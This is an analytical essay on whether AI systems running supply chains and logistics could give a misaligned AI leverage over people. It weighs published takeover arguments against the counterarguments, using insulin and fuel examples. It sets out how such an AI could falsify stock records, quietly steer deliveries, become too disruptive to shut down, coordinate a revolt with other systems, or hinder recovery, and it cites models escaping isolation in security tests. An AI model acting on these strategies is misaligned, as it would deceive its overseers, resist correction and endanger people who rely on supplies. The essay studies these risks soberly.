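# AI-run logistics and supply chains as a source of leverage for misaligned AI

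## How goods reach people, and what software decides along the way

A supply chain is the set of firms, stores, vehicles and records through which a good passes from raw material to user. Logistics is the work of storing and moving goods within it. For decades, computer programs have calculated much of what firms order, where they keep it and which vehicle carries it. Firms are now passing some of these decisions to AI systems, including agents built on language models, which can read instructions in ordinary language and operate other software. Nearly everyone gets food, fuel and medicine through supply chains, so it matters how much power these systems would have if their aims conflicted with people's.

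Misaligned AI here means an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A forecasting program with a bug can do great damage without being misaligned, because the damage serves no aim. Leverage means the ability to change what others do by controlling something they need. A supplier who can withhold fuel until a customer accepts new terms has leverage, while a warehouse fire cuts off supplies without giving anyone leverage. Leverage can work through open threats, but also without them, as when people keep running a system they distrust because they fear that stopping it would disrupt their deliveries.

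### From the factory to the pharmacy

The delivery of a carton of insulin involves most of the important decisions in a supply chain. *Factors Impacting Pharmaceutical Prices and Affordability*, a review of the drug trade, says medicines usually go through primary manufacturing, secondary manufacturing, a distribution centre, a wholesaler, and then a pharmacy or hospital. Insulin must stay cold the whole way, typically between 2 and 8°C according to *Insulin Access Enhancement in India*, so a long wait on a warm loading dock can ruin it.

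Months before a patient collects the carton, the manufacturer's planners forecast how much insulin each market will use and set production to match. *An ERP Implementation Method* (2019) describes how one pharmaceutical company used to do this kind of planning. After the books closed each month, staff gathered sales and forecast figures from several systems, checked them and typed them by hand into the production-planning software. Demand analysts and supply planners worked out separate numbers, reconciled them and took the result to senior executives.

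Replenishment, the decision of what to reorder, how much and when, happens at every stage, but its timing varies widely. In *Challenges constraining availability and affordability of insulin in Bengaluru region (Karnataka, India)*, wholesalers said that a chain pharmacy can get an out-of-stock medicine within a few hours, while most independent pharmacies order insulin weekly or monthly. A mistaken order at an independent pharmacy may therefore go uncorrected for weeks.

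At the warehouse, the carton of insulin needs a place in a cold room. A dispatcher, the person who assigns loads to vehicles, drivers and times and deals with problems, then has to find a refrigerated vehicle with enough room and put its stops in a workable order.

Problems with documents can stop the carton at any of these points. In the European Union, a qualified person must certify each batch of a medicine before the maker can release it for sale, and shipments from abroad also need customs clearance. The recipient checks the temperature log on arrival. Even when the carton is already in the right lorry, changing its batch's status to "on hold" in a database can stop the delivery as effectively as removing the lorry.

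No single program follows the carton from end to end. *A Blockchain Secured Pharmaceutical Distribution System to Fight Counterfeiting* points out that each firm in the drug chain generally runs its own system and shares little data with the others. An AI system inside one firm would therefore control only that firm's stretch of the journey.

### Planning, execution and handling

These decisions fall into three layers. Planning covers how much to make, what to stock and where to stock it over the coming weeks or months. Execution assigns actual orders and loads, down to which carton goes on which lorry that morning. Physical handling is the lifting, picking, driving and unloading.

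Conventional software operated in all three layers long before language-model agents arrived. *Operations & Supply Chain Management*, an encyclopaedic survey by Petropoulos, Akkermans and colleagues (2025), reduces inventory planning to three questions: where to stock a product, when to reorder it and how much to order. Planning programs answered them with demand forecasts, using methods that range from simple extrapolation to machine learning, and with rules for when to trigger an order. They also sorted thousands of products into classes so managers could focus on the valuable ones. Some of these problems are too hard to solve exactly at full size, so programs rely on rules of thumb that give good answers quickly. One example is finding the cheapest schedule for ordering many products together, which is hard even when demand is certain.

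Researchers had also tried having software handle dealings between firms. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (2021) reviewed work on software agents, programs that act on behalf of a buyer or supplier, and found that most of it automated choosing supply-chain partners and assigning orders to them.

Warehouse programs choose where to store goods, group several customers' orders into one picking trip and calculate the picker's path. Online retailers often spread individual units of a product across many shelves, so that one is likely to be near the other items in an order. Routing programs take a list of deliveries and a fleet, and search for a cheap set of routes that meets delivery times without overloading any vehicle.

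Microsoft relied on an optimisation program to manage its own servers before it introduced language models. For each request, the program chooses the hardware supplier, the delivery date and the position in the data centre, weighing costs such as shipping and delay. Human planners then confirm that the result meets business needs. According to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025), the planners often could not see why the program had made a choice and had to ask the engineers who built it. A language model now answers many of those questions, so the planners now base their approval partly on its explanations.

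Machines do part of the physical handling. Cranes, conveyors and guided vehicles on fixed paths came first, and newer mobile robots use computer vision to navigate. In many warehouses, people still walk to the shelves and collect the items shown on an electronic list. A program can direct that work without controlling any robots, because the workers take what the list shows.

*SCOPE* (2026) treats retail replenishment as four linked decisions: which products a location carries, which upstream site supplies them, how often deliveries come and which route they take. Each decision sets the inputs for the next, so a change to the product range alters the loads and the possible routes. Whoever sets the planning figures therefore influences what lorries carry and where they go, without touching the dispatch system. Language-model agents could connect more of this work. In the design described in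 *Rethinking Supply Chain Planning* (2025), agents interpret a planner's request, track stock, flag items that may run out and draft the orders.

### Just-in-time

Stock ties up money and space. A just-in-time system keeps little stock by having goods arrive shortly before they are used. Toyota, which developed the method, describes it as making "only what is needed, when it is needed, and in the amount needed".

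*Section 7. Modernization of Facilities*, from Toyota's own company history, reports that until 1954 each workshop sent its parts on whether or not the next one needed them. Parts piled up until the machine assembly plant resembled a storeroom, yet the right ones were often missing. Early in the month, assembly ran at about half the planned volume while workers waited, and at the end of the month the plant sped up the conveyor to catch up. Then Toyota learned from a trade publication that Lockheed, the American aircraft maker, had saved $250,000 a year and 60,000 square feet of storage with a "supermarket" method. Toyota took this to mean that each stage should fetch only what it needed from the one before it, as a shopper does. It later added a card, the kanban, that states the product and the quantity.

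Teaching notes from MIT describe the kanban as an information system and argue that central planning cannot achieve just-in-time production, which relies on people at each process to replace only what the next process has taken. A firm whose central software computes every order still keeps stock low, but the people at each process no longer make those decisions.

*Spread Too Thin* (Ortiz, 2023) tracks about 185 listed manufacturers that adopted just-in-time, within a sample of about 2,500 firms from 1971 to 2019. After adoption, stock fell by about 13% relative to sales, sales rose by 9% and sales per worker rose by 7.5%. Ortiz does not attribute these changes entirely to just-in-time, because more productive firms may be more likely to adopt it. Adopters' sales were also 30% to 50% more sensitive to order backlogs across the economy. When bad weather struck a supplier, adopters' sales fell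 by 8.6% more than those of other firms, though this effect is clear only in the stricter of two comparisons. The study covers only manufacturers, so its results may not hold for pharmacies or hospitals.

Factories have long depended on transport. Henry Ford's *My Life and Work* (1922) says that with perfect transport a factory would need no stock, and that Ford's own stock was too high in 1921 because transport had been so bad. In February 1997, a fire shut a factory of Aisin Seiki, the main supplier of a brake valve for Toyota's cars, when Toyota's plants reportedly held only enough valves for four hours. Toyota halted production, but only briefly, because it and its suppliers quickly made replacements elsewhere.

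Reliable information matters as much. Suppose a pharmacy uses 10 cartons of insulin a day, its wholesaler takes two days to deliver, and its software reorders when recorded stock falls to 25 cartons. If the record overstates the stock by 20, the software places the order when only 5 cartons are left. Those last half a day, so the pharmacy has no insulin for a day and a half. If the software reordered at 100 cartons instead, the same error would leave 80, enough for eight days, and the delivery would arrive before the pharmacy ran out.

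Specialists disagree about how much just-in-time supply is to blame when goods run short. The Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes the method, rejects the common claim that low stocks caused the pandemic shortages. ASCM (2023), a supply-chain association, cites Browning and de Treville's view that Toyota's system works best in stable, predictable and repetitive settings. An ordering system that nobody can trust removes that stability, whether or not low stocks caused the pandemic shortages.

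### Four ways to measure a lever

Any lever can be judged by four measures, whether a union, a government or an AI system holds it. Speed is the time from the interference to the first serious harm. Reach is the number of people who lose something they need. Reversibility is the time and effort needed to restore supply, plus any damage that remains afterwards. Attribution is how easily people can tell from the event who is responsible. Clear attribution helps an actor who makes open threats, because the victims must know whom to obey, but hinders one who wants to act unnoticed.

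On 28 April 2025, the power grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed 27 seconds after the first generators failed, according to the preliminary timeline from ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. Digital Substation, a trade outlet, puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds in its account of the final report. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to FAU (2025), a German university. Operators needed about 12 hours to restore the grid in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Finding the causes took almost eleven months. The expert panel's final report, published on 20 March 2026, described many interacting factors (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). It did not assign legal liability, which is a matter for national authorities, as the Portuguese government's *Blackout* (2026) explains.

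A hardware fault stopped T2, the system through which banks in the euro area settle large payments with one another, for about 10 hours on 27 February 2025, according to the European Central Bank's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025*. Staff at first suspected the database, which delayed the switch to the backup site. TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that the outage held up welfare payments to more than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, as well as many salaries and pensions in Austria. T2 was disrupted twice more in the summer of 2026, and the central bank soon traced both disruptions to one software update, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*.

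Failures in logistics cause harm much more slowly than failures in the grid or payments, which take seconds and hours respectively. If a program fails to send an order, nobody is hurt until the stock further down the chain runs out, which takes days for some goods and months for others. A logistics failure could affect at least as many people, since everyone eats, but deliveries run through many firms with separate software, while the Iberian fault spread through one connected network. Harm on that scale would need either a few systems that serve most of the market or a correlated failure, in which many systems misbehave at once from a shared cause. Recovery is also slower, because refilling the shelves takes at least one lead time, the time between placing an order and receiving the goods, and insulin spoiled by heat can't be recovered. Attribution is probably hardest in logistics, because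 a short order or a late lorry has many innocent explanations and the evidence is spread across different firms' records.

Harm from interfering with supply chains is "slow but broad" in that it starts only when stocks run out, days to months after the interference, and could then reach most of a population. The hypothesis that this would give a misaligned AI leverage holds only if AI systems decide enough of what moves, people cannot get the goods another way in time, and those who go short would change their conduct to get supplies back. The second condition depends on two durations. Time to survive is how long a supply chain can meet demand after one of its parts stops, and time to recover is how long that part takes to work again. If people can restore deliveries within the time to survive, supplies never run out, and a threat to cut them off would give the AI little leverage. If recovery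 takes longer, users go without for the difference between the two.

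## The case that running supply chains would give misaligned AI broad leverage

The people who have argued most prominently that AI could take power from humanity say little about logistics. They expect AI systems to run much of the economy and mention warehouses and vehicles alongside lawsuits, trading and war. Anyone asking whether supply chains in particular would give a misaligned AI leverage has to build the case from those general arguments.

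### AI in charge before anything goes wrong

In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Christiano (2023) describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In this scenario, AI systems already design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, handle complicated lawsuits and make most trades before anything bad happens. He says he doesn't understand how an Amazon warehouse works even now but trusts that somebody does, whereas in his scenario hardly any human would.

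When people can't follow a system's decisions, they have to train it on results and leave other AI systems to watch over it. Such a system can score well by doing the job or by corrupting the measurement. A warehouse program scored on recorded stock, for example, could fill the shelves or falsify the records. If supervisors penalise false records, the program may learn to keep accurate ones or to cheat only where nobody will look. Christiano thinks it is unclear which it would learn. At the extreme, a system could protect its score by taking away people's power to correct it. Christiano also considers systems with an unrelated aim that behave well in training only so that developers will deploy them unchanged.

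A single misaligned system would pose little danger, because others would oppose it or alert people. Christiano worries about the point at which AI systems could take over by acting together, because every system with the same flaw would then get its chance at the same time. If society could not recover from so many failures at once, people would also lose their main deterrent, the threat to correct or replace any system that misbehaves.

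Christiano calls these conclusions speculative and puts their likelihood in the "tens of percent". He said people would probably have survived if the deep-learning systems of 2023 had all failed together. When a listener suggested that losing the power grid might already kill much of humanity, he agreed this was plausible and added that if every car failed, that might be enough to kill everyone. He did not find that claim striking, because people have long depended on machines that could fail. He had set out to defend a different claim, that AI systems might want to take control.

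In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, leaving aside why they would try. He argues that they would not need to be smarter than humans. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Those copies could earn money and rent hardware to run more copies.

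Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop misaligned AI by switching off the servers, because by then AI systems would work throughout the economy, perhaps operating large numbers of cars, robots and weapons. They could also recruit human allies to acquire property and servers that the authorities would not know to shut down. Many companies and governments would have AI and might check one another, but Karnofsky argues that this would not help if the AI systems sided with one another, because the outcome would then depend on the total numbers and resources of AIs and humans. Supply chains matter to this argument mainly because running vehicles and warehouses would let AI software move things in the physical world, which it cannot do from a server alone.

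*Takeover Not Required*, a single-author essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in every intellectual capacity. It argues that such an AI would not have to seize infrastructure, because people will willingly give it control. Its main examples of infrastructure are the power grid, the financial system and the internet. The essay describes two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One firm's staff study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other firm follows its AI without review. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can execute hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

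The comparison fits some parts of logistics better than others. A pharmacy that orders insulin once a week loses little if a person spends ten minutes checking the order. A dispatcher who has to reassign 200 lorries after a motorway closes doesn't have that much time, and a carrier that waits for human approval may lose the load to a rival. Competition should therefore push people out of dispatch sooner than out of weekly planning.

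MIRI also argues that removing an AI becomes harder with each generation. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, people come to see turning the AI off as letting 100 people die every week rather than as a return to normal. Even brief shutdowns meet resistance. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in tribute, but settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights after critics warned of lost production and deaths.

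### The argument for supply chains, premise by premise

Applied to logistics, the case rests on five premises.

1. **AI systems decide most of what moves.** If people still review and overrule most orders and routes, an AI cannot hold back goods for long. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect the handover. They think AI will eventually make better and faster supply-chain decisions, so that firms which insist on strict human oversight will lose ground to firms which do not.
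2. **Stocks are thin.** Buffer stock determines the time to survive. A town with three months of a medicine in its pharmacies can wait out a dispute that would be an emergency in a town with three days of it.
3. **People cannot take over in time.** A manual fallback needs staff who know the work, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it replaces them. A carrier that expects to automate dispatch next year has little reason to train dispatchers now.
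4. **Many systems act together.** If one carrier's AI withholds deliveries, its customers can hire another carrier.
5. **Whoever controls the goods can turn that control into power.** People who go short might not give in. They might ration, seize the warehouses or fetch the goods themselves.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had a 70% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a 17% chance that all five were true. But the premises are linked. A firm that lets AI decide nearly everything will probably employ fewer people who could take over, and a firm that trusts its forecasts may cut its stocks. If AI decides most flows, the fallback is therefore likely to be poor, so the chance that all five premises are true would be higher than 17%.

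Thin stocks give an AI leverage only if they run out before people can take over its work. If the pharmacies a wholesaler supplies hold 10 days of stock and its staff need 30 days to restore deliveries without the AI, patients go without medicine for 20 days.

Christiano says that almost any single step could be removed from his scenario and some risk would remain, because AI systems that run the whole economy have many routes to power. An argument about logistics alone depends more on each step. For instance, if AI systems at different firms don't act together, a stoppage at one firm is mostly an opportunity for its competitors.

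### Three forms of leverage

An AI system that runs deliveries could gain leverage by stopping them, by quietly making them worse or redirecting them, or by becoming too disruptive to remove. Some of these forms of leverage depend on more of the five premises than others.

To gain leverage by stopping deliveries, an AI would have to stop all of them. The effect would also be slow and visible, so people would have until their stocks ran out to find other carriers, call in staff and ration what they had. Shutting the system down would be an easy decision, since it would no longer be delivering anything.

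An AI could also interfere quietly, by favouring some customers or regions over others when vehicles are scarce, or by letting service decline wherever people were trying to reduce its role. This doesn't require shortages, so it matters less whether stocks are thin, and a single large firm's system could do it without allies. Such interference would be hard to trace, especially if the AI kept the records that might show a pattern. But secrecy limits what the AI can gain, because customers who don't know why their deliveries are late can't respond to a demand, and they will look for another supplier if service stays poor. Quiet interference is better suited to building up resources, such as contracts and money for people who favour the AI, than to making anyone obey.

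An AI can gain leverage without any hostile act if removing it would be too disruptive. Suppose auditors at the same wholesaler, which has ten days of cover and needs 30 days to recover, find signs that the planning AI pursues aims nobody gave it. Switching it off at once would leave patients without medicine for 20 days, while leaving it on carries a risk that the auditors can't measure. The managers may well leave it on. The AI would then have influenced their decision without threatening anyone, and it might not even have foreseen the choice. Its leverage comes from the firm's dependence. Removing a perfectly obedient AI would be just as disruptive, but nobody would have a reason to remove it.

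The managers could instead replace the system in stages, building up stock to 30 days and training staff so that they can switch off the AI without a shortage. Dependence gives strong leverage only when people need to act faster than they can prepare, or when they can't agree that they need to act. MIRI expects disagreement to be the usual obstacle, because experts would dispute whether a given system was dangerous, its benefits would be obvious, and no single authority is trusted enough across countries and parties to settle the matter. This argument seems more convincing for a worldwide shutdown than for one wholesaler, which can change its software without anyone else's consent.

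Kulveit and colleagues describe a related process, gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. In their example, farmers, logistics workers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers can pay for it, and customers can pay mainly because they work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI does most of the work, workers receive less money, and what firms produce depends less on what people want. At the extreme, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

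Competition drives gradual disempowerment, just as it drives firms to depend on an AI they can't easily remove, and neither requires an attack. A planning AI that managers dare not switch off keeps its position, and if it is misaligned it can go on pursuing its aims. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people could end up without influence or, in the worst case, without food, even if every AI followed its instructions faithfully. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories of this kind, in which humanity dies out although no single human or AI is the cause. Gradual disempowerment therefore doesn't itself give a misaligned AI leverage, but it could make leverage easier to get, because people who earn and spend less have less say over which supply chains survive and who runs them.

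### Would separate systems act together?

Large-scale stoppages depend most on many systems acting together, which is also the premise people disagree about most sharply. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt, where both loyalty and rebellion can sustain themselves. While each AI expects the others to stay loyal, rebelling is a losing move, because the others will help people suppress it. If each expects the others to rebel, joining becomes the better choice.

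Suppose a system gains three points by joining a takeover that succeeds and loses seven by joining one that fails. It does better by joining only when the chance of success is above 70%. That chance is close to zero if almost no other systems are likely to join, so every system behaves, and close to one if almost all of them are, so every system joins. The systems can have the same aims in both cases and differ only in what they expect of one another. Christiano thinks a war or another shock that weakened human control could shift those expectations, and that a few early defections could then draw in more. Fewer early defections would be needed if a joint takeover were easier.

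Shared training methods give some reason to expect different firms' systems to behave similarly. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven methods for making AI safe against seven conditions in which such methods might fail. The methods that burden developers least are training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. These share almost all their weaknesses. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai based their assessments on reasoning, not experiments, and call them exploratory. Even if they are right, two systems whose training failed in the same way could end up with different aims and no reason to help each other.

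Experiments have shown that models from rival developers make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

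In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated), compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. A surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction, so a model that always answered 40% and one that always answered 60% would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that any finding of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one picks.

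These results are better evidence that AI systems running supply chains could have correlated failures than that they could carry out a joint plan. If the ordering systems of several supermarket chains misjudge demand in the same way, the chains may all run short in the same week, which would do harm without giving anyone leverage.

Systems that shared an aim would still have to choose the same moment and the same action, perhaps without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players win by independently making the same choice, such as naming the same number between 1 and 100. The models often matched or beat people, and models from one family coordinated better than mixed groups did. But humans clearly outperformed the main group of models on a set of questions first put to people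 in Nottingham. The models tended to pick the middle option where people were drawn to something more familiar from their culture. Giving a model more time to reason did not help, and sometimes made it worse. A player who guessed wrong only missed the prize, whereas an AI that misjudged when to rebel would expose itself, so success at the games is weak evidence of whether models would take that risk.

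The main reason to doubt that the AI systems would act together is that rival firms own them. Each firm wants its AI to serve the firm, and will probably use other AI systems to check that it does. A carrier's AI cannot inspect the code or training of a competitor's AI, so it cannot easily tell whether the other shares its aims. A message proposing that both hold back deliveries might come from a security team posing as an AI. Almost any method that let the two systems prove their intentions to each other would also help their owners discover them. The systems with the most influence over deliveries would also lose the most if a revolt failed.

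These obstacles are serious, but they apply mostly to explicit agreements. In Christiano's account, AI systems don't need a pact if a public event leads them all to the same conclusion at once. The AI systems that firms use as monitors could also share the flaw they are supposed to catch. There may also be fewer rival systems than there seem to be, if many firms rent their planning software from the same supplier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models from more than one developer acted against their developers' intentions in security tests, reaching real systems or escaping isolation, though such misbehaviour falls far short of coordination between competitors.

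Open coordination is even harder because logistics is slow. Systems that withheld food or medicine would have to hold out until stocks ran down, while every owner investigated and any system that resumed deliveries could win its rivals' customers. Quiet steering does not require systems to hold out together, and neither does being too hard to remove. A misaligned AI could have either form of leverage inside a single firm, but only over that firm's deliveries.

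## The case that this leverage is weak

There are two arguments that running supply chains would give a misaligned AI little leverage. The first is that missed deliveries do harm slowly enough for people to prevent most of it. The second is that an AI that broke supply chains would damage itself, because it needs chips, spare parts and electricity that depend on them. Either argument could hold without the other, since customers could still switch to another carrier even if the AI no longer needed people, and an AI that nobody could replace in time might still not survive a stoppage.

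### Time to respond

Suppose the software that runs a region's fuel deliveries stops sending out tankers. As with the medicine wholesaler, stocks cover 10 days of normal use and full recovery takes 30 days, so the region goes without fuel for 20 days if people change nothing in the meantime.

People would probably not sit and watch this happen. A software stoppage leaves the fuel, the tankers, the roads and the drivers intact. Depot managers could phone drivers and send them to the emptiest stations, working from paper lists and local knowledge. Their routes would be worse than the software's, but even poor deliveries slow the fall in stocks. The government could also ration fuel. If stock is measured in days of normal use, and use and deliveries as fractions of normal use, then

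days until stocks run out = stock ÷ (use − deliveries)

Rationing that cuts use to 60% of normal would stretch the ten days to about 17. Improvised deliveries that supply 30% of normal use would stretch them to about 14. Doing both would stretch them to about 33, which is long enough to restore full service.

Buyers who have a choice of supplier can switch. A supermarket whose haulier misses two mornings' deliveries will ring other hauliers, who gain from taking the business. The first haulier can go back to its old software or buy a rival product. A firm that loses its dispatch software can recover more easily than Toyota could after the 1997 fire, because its lorries and warehouses still work.

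The delay before shortages begin also weakens the threat. An AI that threatened to stop fuel deliveries would reveal itself at least nine days before the pumps ran dry. In that time, people could cut its access to the dispatch system, check whether it could carry out the threat, and look for similar systems elsewhere. An AI in control of a power grid could do harm before anyone had read its demands, so an AI with access to both the grid and fuel deliveries would have little reason to choose deliveries.

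All this assumes that people start early. Suppose the AI keeps its records looking normal for five days while no tankers move, and only then do people begin to ration and improvise. With these measures, the remaining five days of stock last about 17 days, but full recovery is 30 days away. The delay therefore causes a 13-day shortage that the region would otherwise have narrowly avoided, during which improvised deliveries meet only half of its needs even under rationing.

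Fuel is a poor choice for this kind of deception, because drivers notice an empty pump. It would work better in a warehouse with thousands of products, where someone has to check the stock to find out that the records are false. People who collect goods from the shelves will come across the gaps while working, but a warehouse that uses robots for picking loses that check unless it sends people in to count.

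People can often restore a service before they know why it failed, as operators in Spain and Portugal did after the 2025 blackout. The cause matters more when the repair could reintroduce it. If an AI planning system caused the failure, a firm would return control to it by restoring the same software from a backup or asking the same AI to draw up the emergency routes.

Rationing and switching have limits too. A driver can skip a journey, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't safely live on 60% of their usual insulin, so only stock and restored deliveries can cover an insulin shortage. Switching works well when a haulier with 5% of a region's lorries fails, since the others need to carry only about 5% more. If hauliers with half the lorries fail together, the rest would have to carry twice their normal load. The argument from time is therefore weaker for a correlated failure than for a failure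 at one firm. It is also weak for an AI that quietly favours some customers, because there is no sudden stoppage to prompt people to act.

### Could people still survive a joint failure?

The most severe case is one in which every advanced AI system fails at once. In February 2023, Christiano said that people would probably survive if all the deep-learning systems of the time failed together while trying to disempower people. He added that survival was not totally obvious and depended on how cleverly the systems failed.

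He did not expect this safety margin to last. Even in his optimistic scenarios, AI systems eventually become able to take over if they act together. People stay safe in those scenarios because they wait to give AI that much power until they have good reason to think it would not use it against them. He also thought that if his worries were justified, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance. That would give people much longer to prepare than the few days that stocks of goods provide.

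AI systems have since become far more able to fail in clever ways. An essay in Planned Obsolescence, an AI newsletter edited by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes coding agents that run for a long time, start and instruct other agents, and leave notes for one another. Models have also broken into real systems during security tests. If AI systems failed together now, they could deliberately hinder recovery, for example by corrupting stock records before deliveries stopped.

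The world's dependence on human labour has changed less. The same essay argues that removing people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%. With no one to run the combine harvesters, everyone who relied on them would starve. But this measures only how much machines depend on people, and people also depend on machines. If farmers lost all their machinery, Cotra expects yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other productive.

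Most farm machinery does not need advanced AI, so losing the AI would do much less damage than losing the tractors. Christiano's answer therefore probably still holds if AI systems merely stop working. It is less likely to hold if they also interfere with the recovery, and it will become less likely to hold as firms hand over more decisions and physical work to AI.

### AI systems need deliveries too

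A data centre needs constant electricity, and its chips eventually fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most advanced AI, lasts about five to seven years. Making a new one requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, which is spread across the world and has only a few important firms at each step. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, and engineers pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would therefore probably destroy itself as well.

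A very capable AI might learn to do all this work, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of succeeding without practice, and that people would detect practice at making chips or maintaining a power grid much more easily than a lie about its aims. The AI could instead coerce or persuade people who already have the skills, but it would need many of them, across many countries, to cooperate. The argument depends on the AI having long-term aims, because otherwise it might not care about surviving. One reader objected that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them.

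Some sceptics of a sudden takeover extend this argument to disruptions that fall short of killing everyone. They argue that power stations and robots need constant maintenance and spare parts, so an AI that disrupted trade badly enough to disempower people would lose its own electricity and equipment within weeks or months. To avoid that, it would first have to automate much of the economy or invent technology that made long supply chains unnecessary. Either would give people time to detect and stop it.

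People more worried about a sudden takeover have answered with a thought experiment. Everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving one AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from abandoned houses and data centres, and each chip runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels work for about 30 years, and the chips might last for decades because the AI would keep them cool and free of dust. When one robot broke, another could repair it.

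The AI would still have to make new chips eventually, but it could use simpler methods than today's firms, which choose theirs for low cost at large scale. Electron-beam lithography, which draws a chip's pattern with a beam of electrons, is too slow for mass production, but its machines are much easier to build than the extreme-ultraviolet ones in leading factories. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slowness by filling enormous warehouses with electron-beam machines.

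The sceptical side accepts that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though slowly and with difficulty. The other side accepts that the AI would need a long time before it could run a chip industry. They still disagree about how much hardware such an AI would need. An AI that needs a data centre also needs the power grid and the people who maintain it, while one that fits on a single chip could keep running after both were gone.

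How soon the AI would have to make its own chips also depends on how long GPUs last. If they last five to seven years, it would have to start soon, but if they last several decades, it could take a generation to learn. However, the thought experiment is about an AI surviving alone on Earth, and surviving would not give it leverage because there would be nobody to influence by withholding deliveries.

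### When could AI do without people?

Cotra (2026) defines this threshold in *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay published by Planned Obsolescence. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. According to the essay, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings. To grow, the population would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. It would eventually need substitutes for any material that ran short.

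The definition covers what AI systems do as well as what they could do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between capability and use to be short, because AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. In January 2026 she thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

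In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated this forecast later in 2026. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

Lee's main reason is that machines spread slowly through the physical world even after they work. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profit margins held it back. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but he expects the company to need years to replace most taxis. Nautilus' *A Reality Check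 on Superhuman AI* similarly argues that a manufacturer can't make more of an advanced product unless the makers of every component also increase production.

Cotra and Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly the lack of AI that can control them well. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and with such AI, many would quickly become useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. Human hands have many touch sensors and can grip an object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

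Once a robot with all the needed abilities exists, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. The time needed depends on how fast production grows. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled production every year, they would pass 100 million in total during the fourteenth year. If production tripled every year, it would take about nine years. These figures assume that no robot wears out. If each robot broke down once a week, a fleet of 100 million would need about 14 million repairs a day.

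Cotra's ten-year forecast depends only partly on humanoid robots, because she thinks a superintelligent AI might also direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades.

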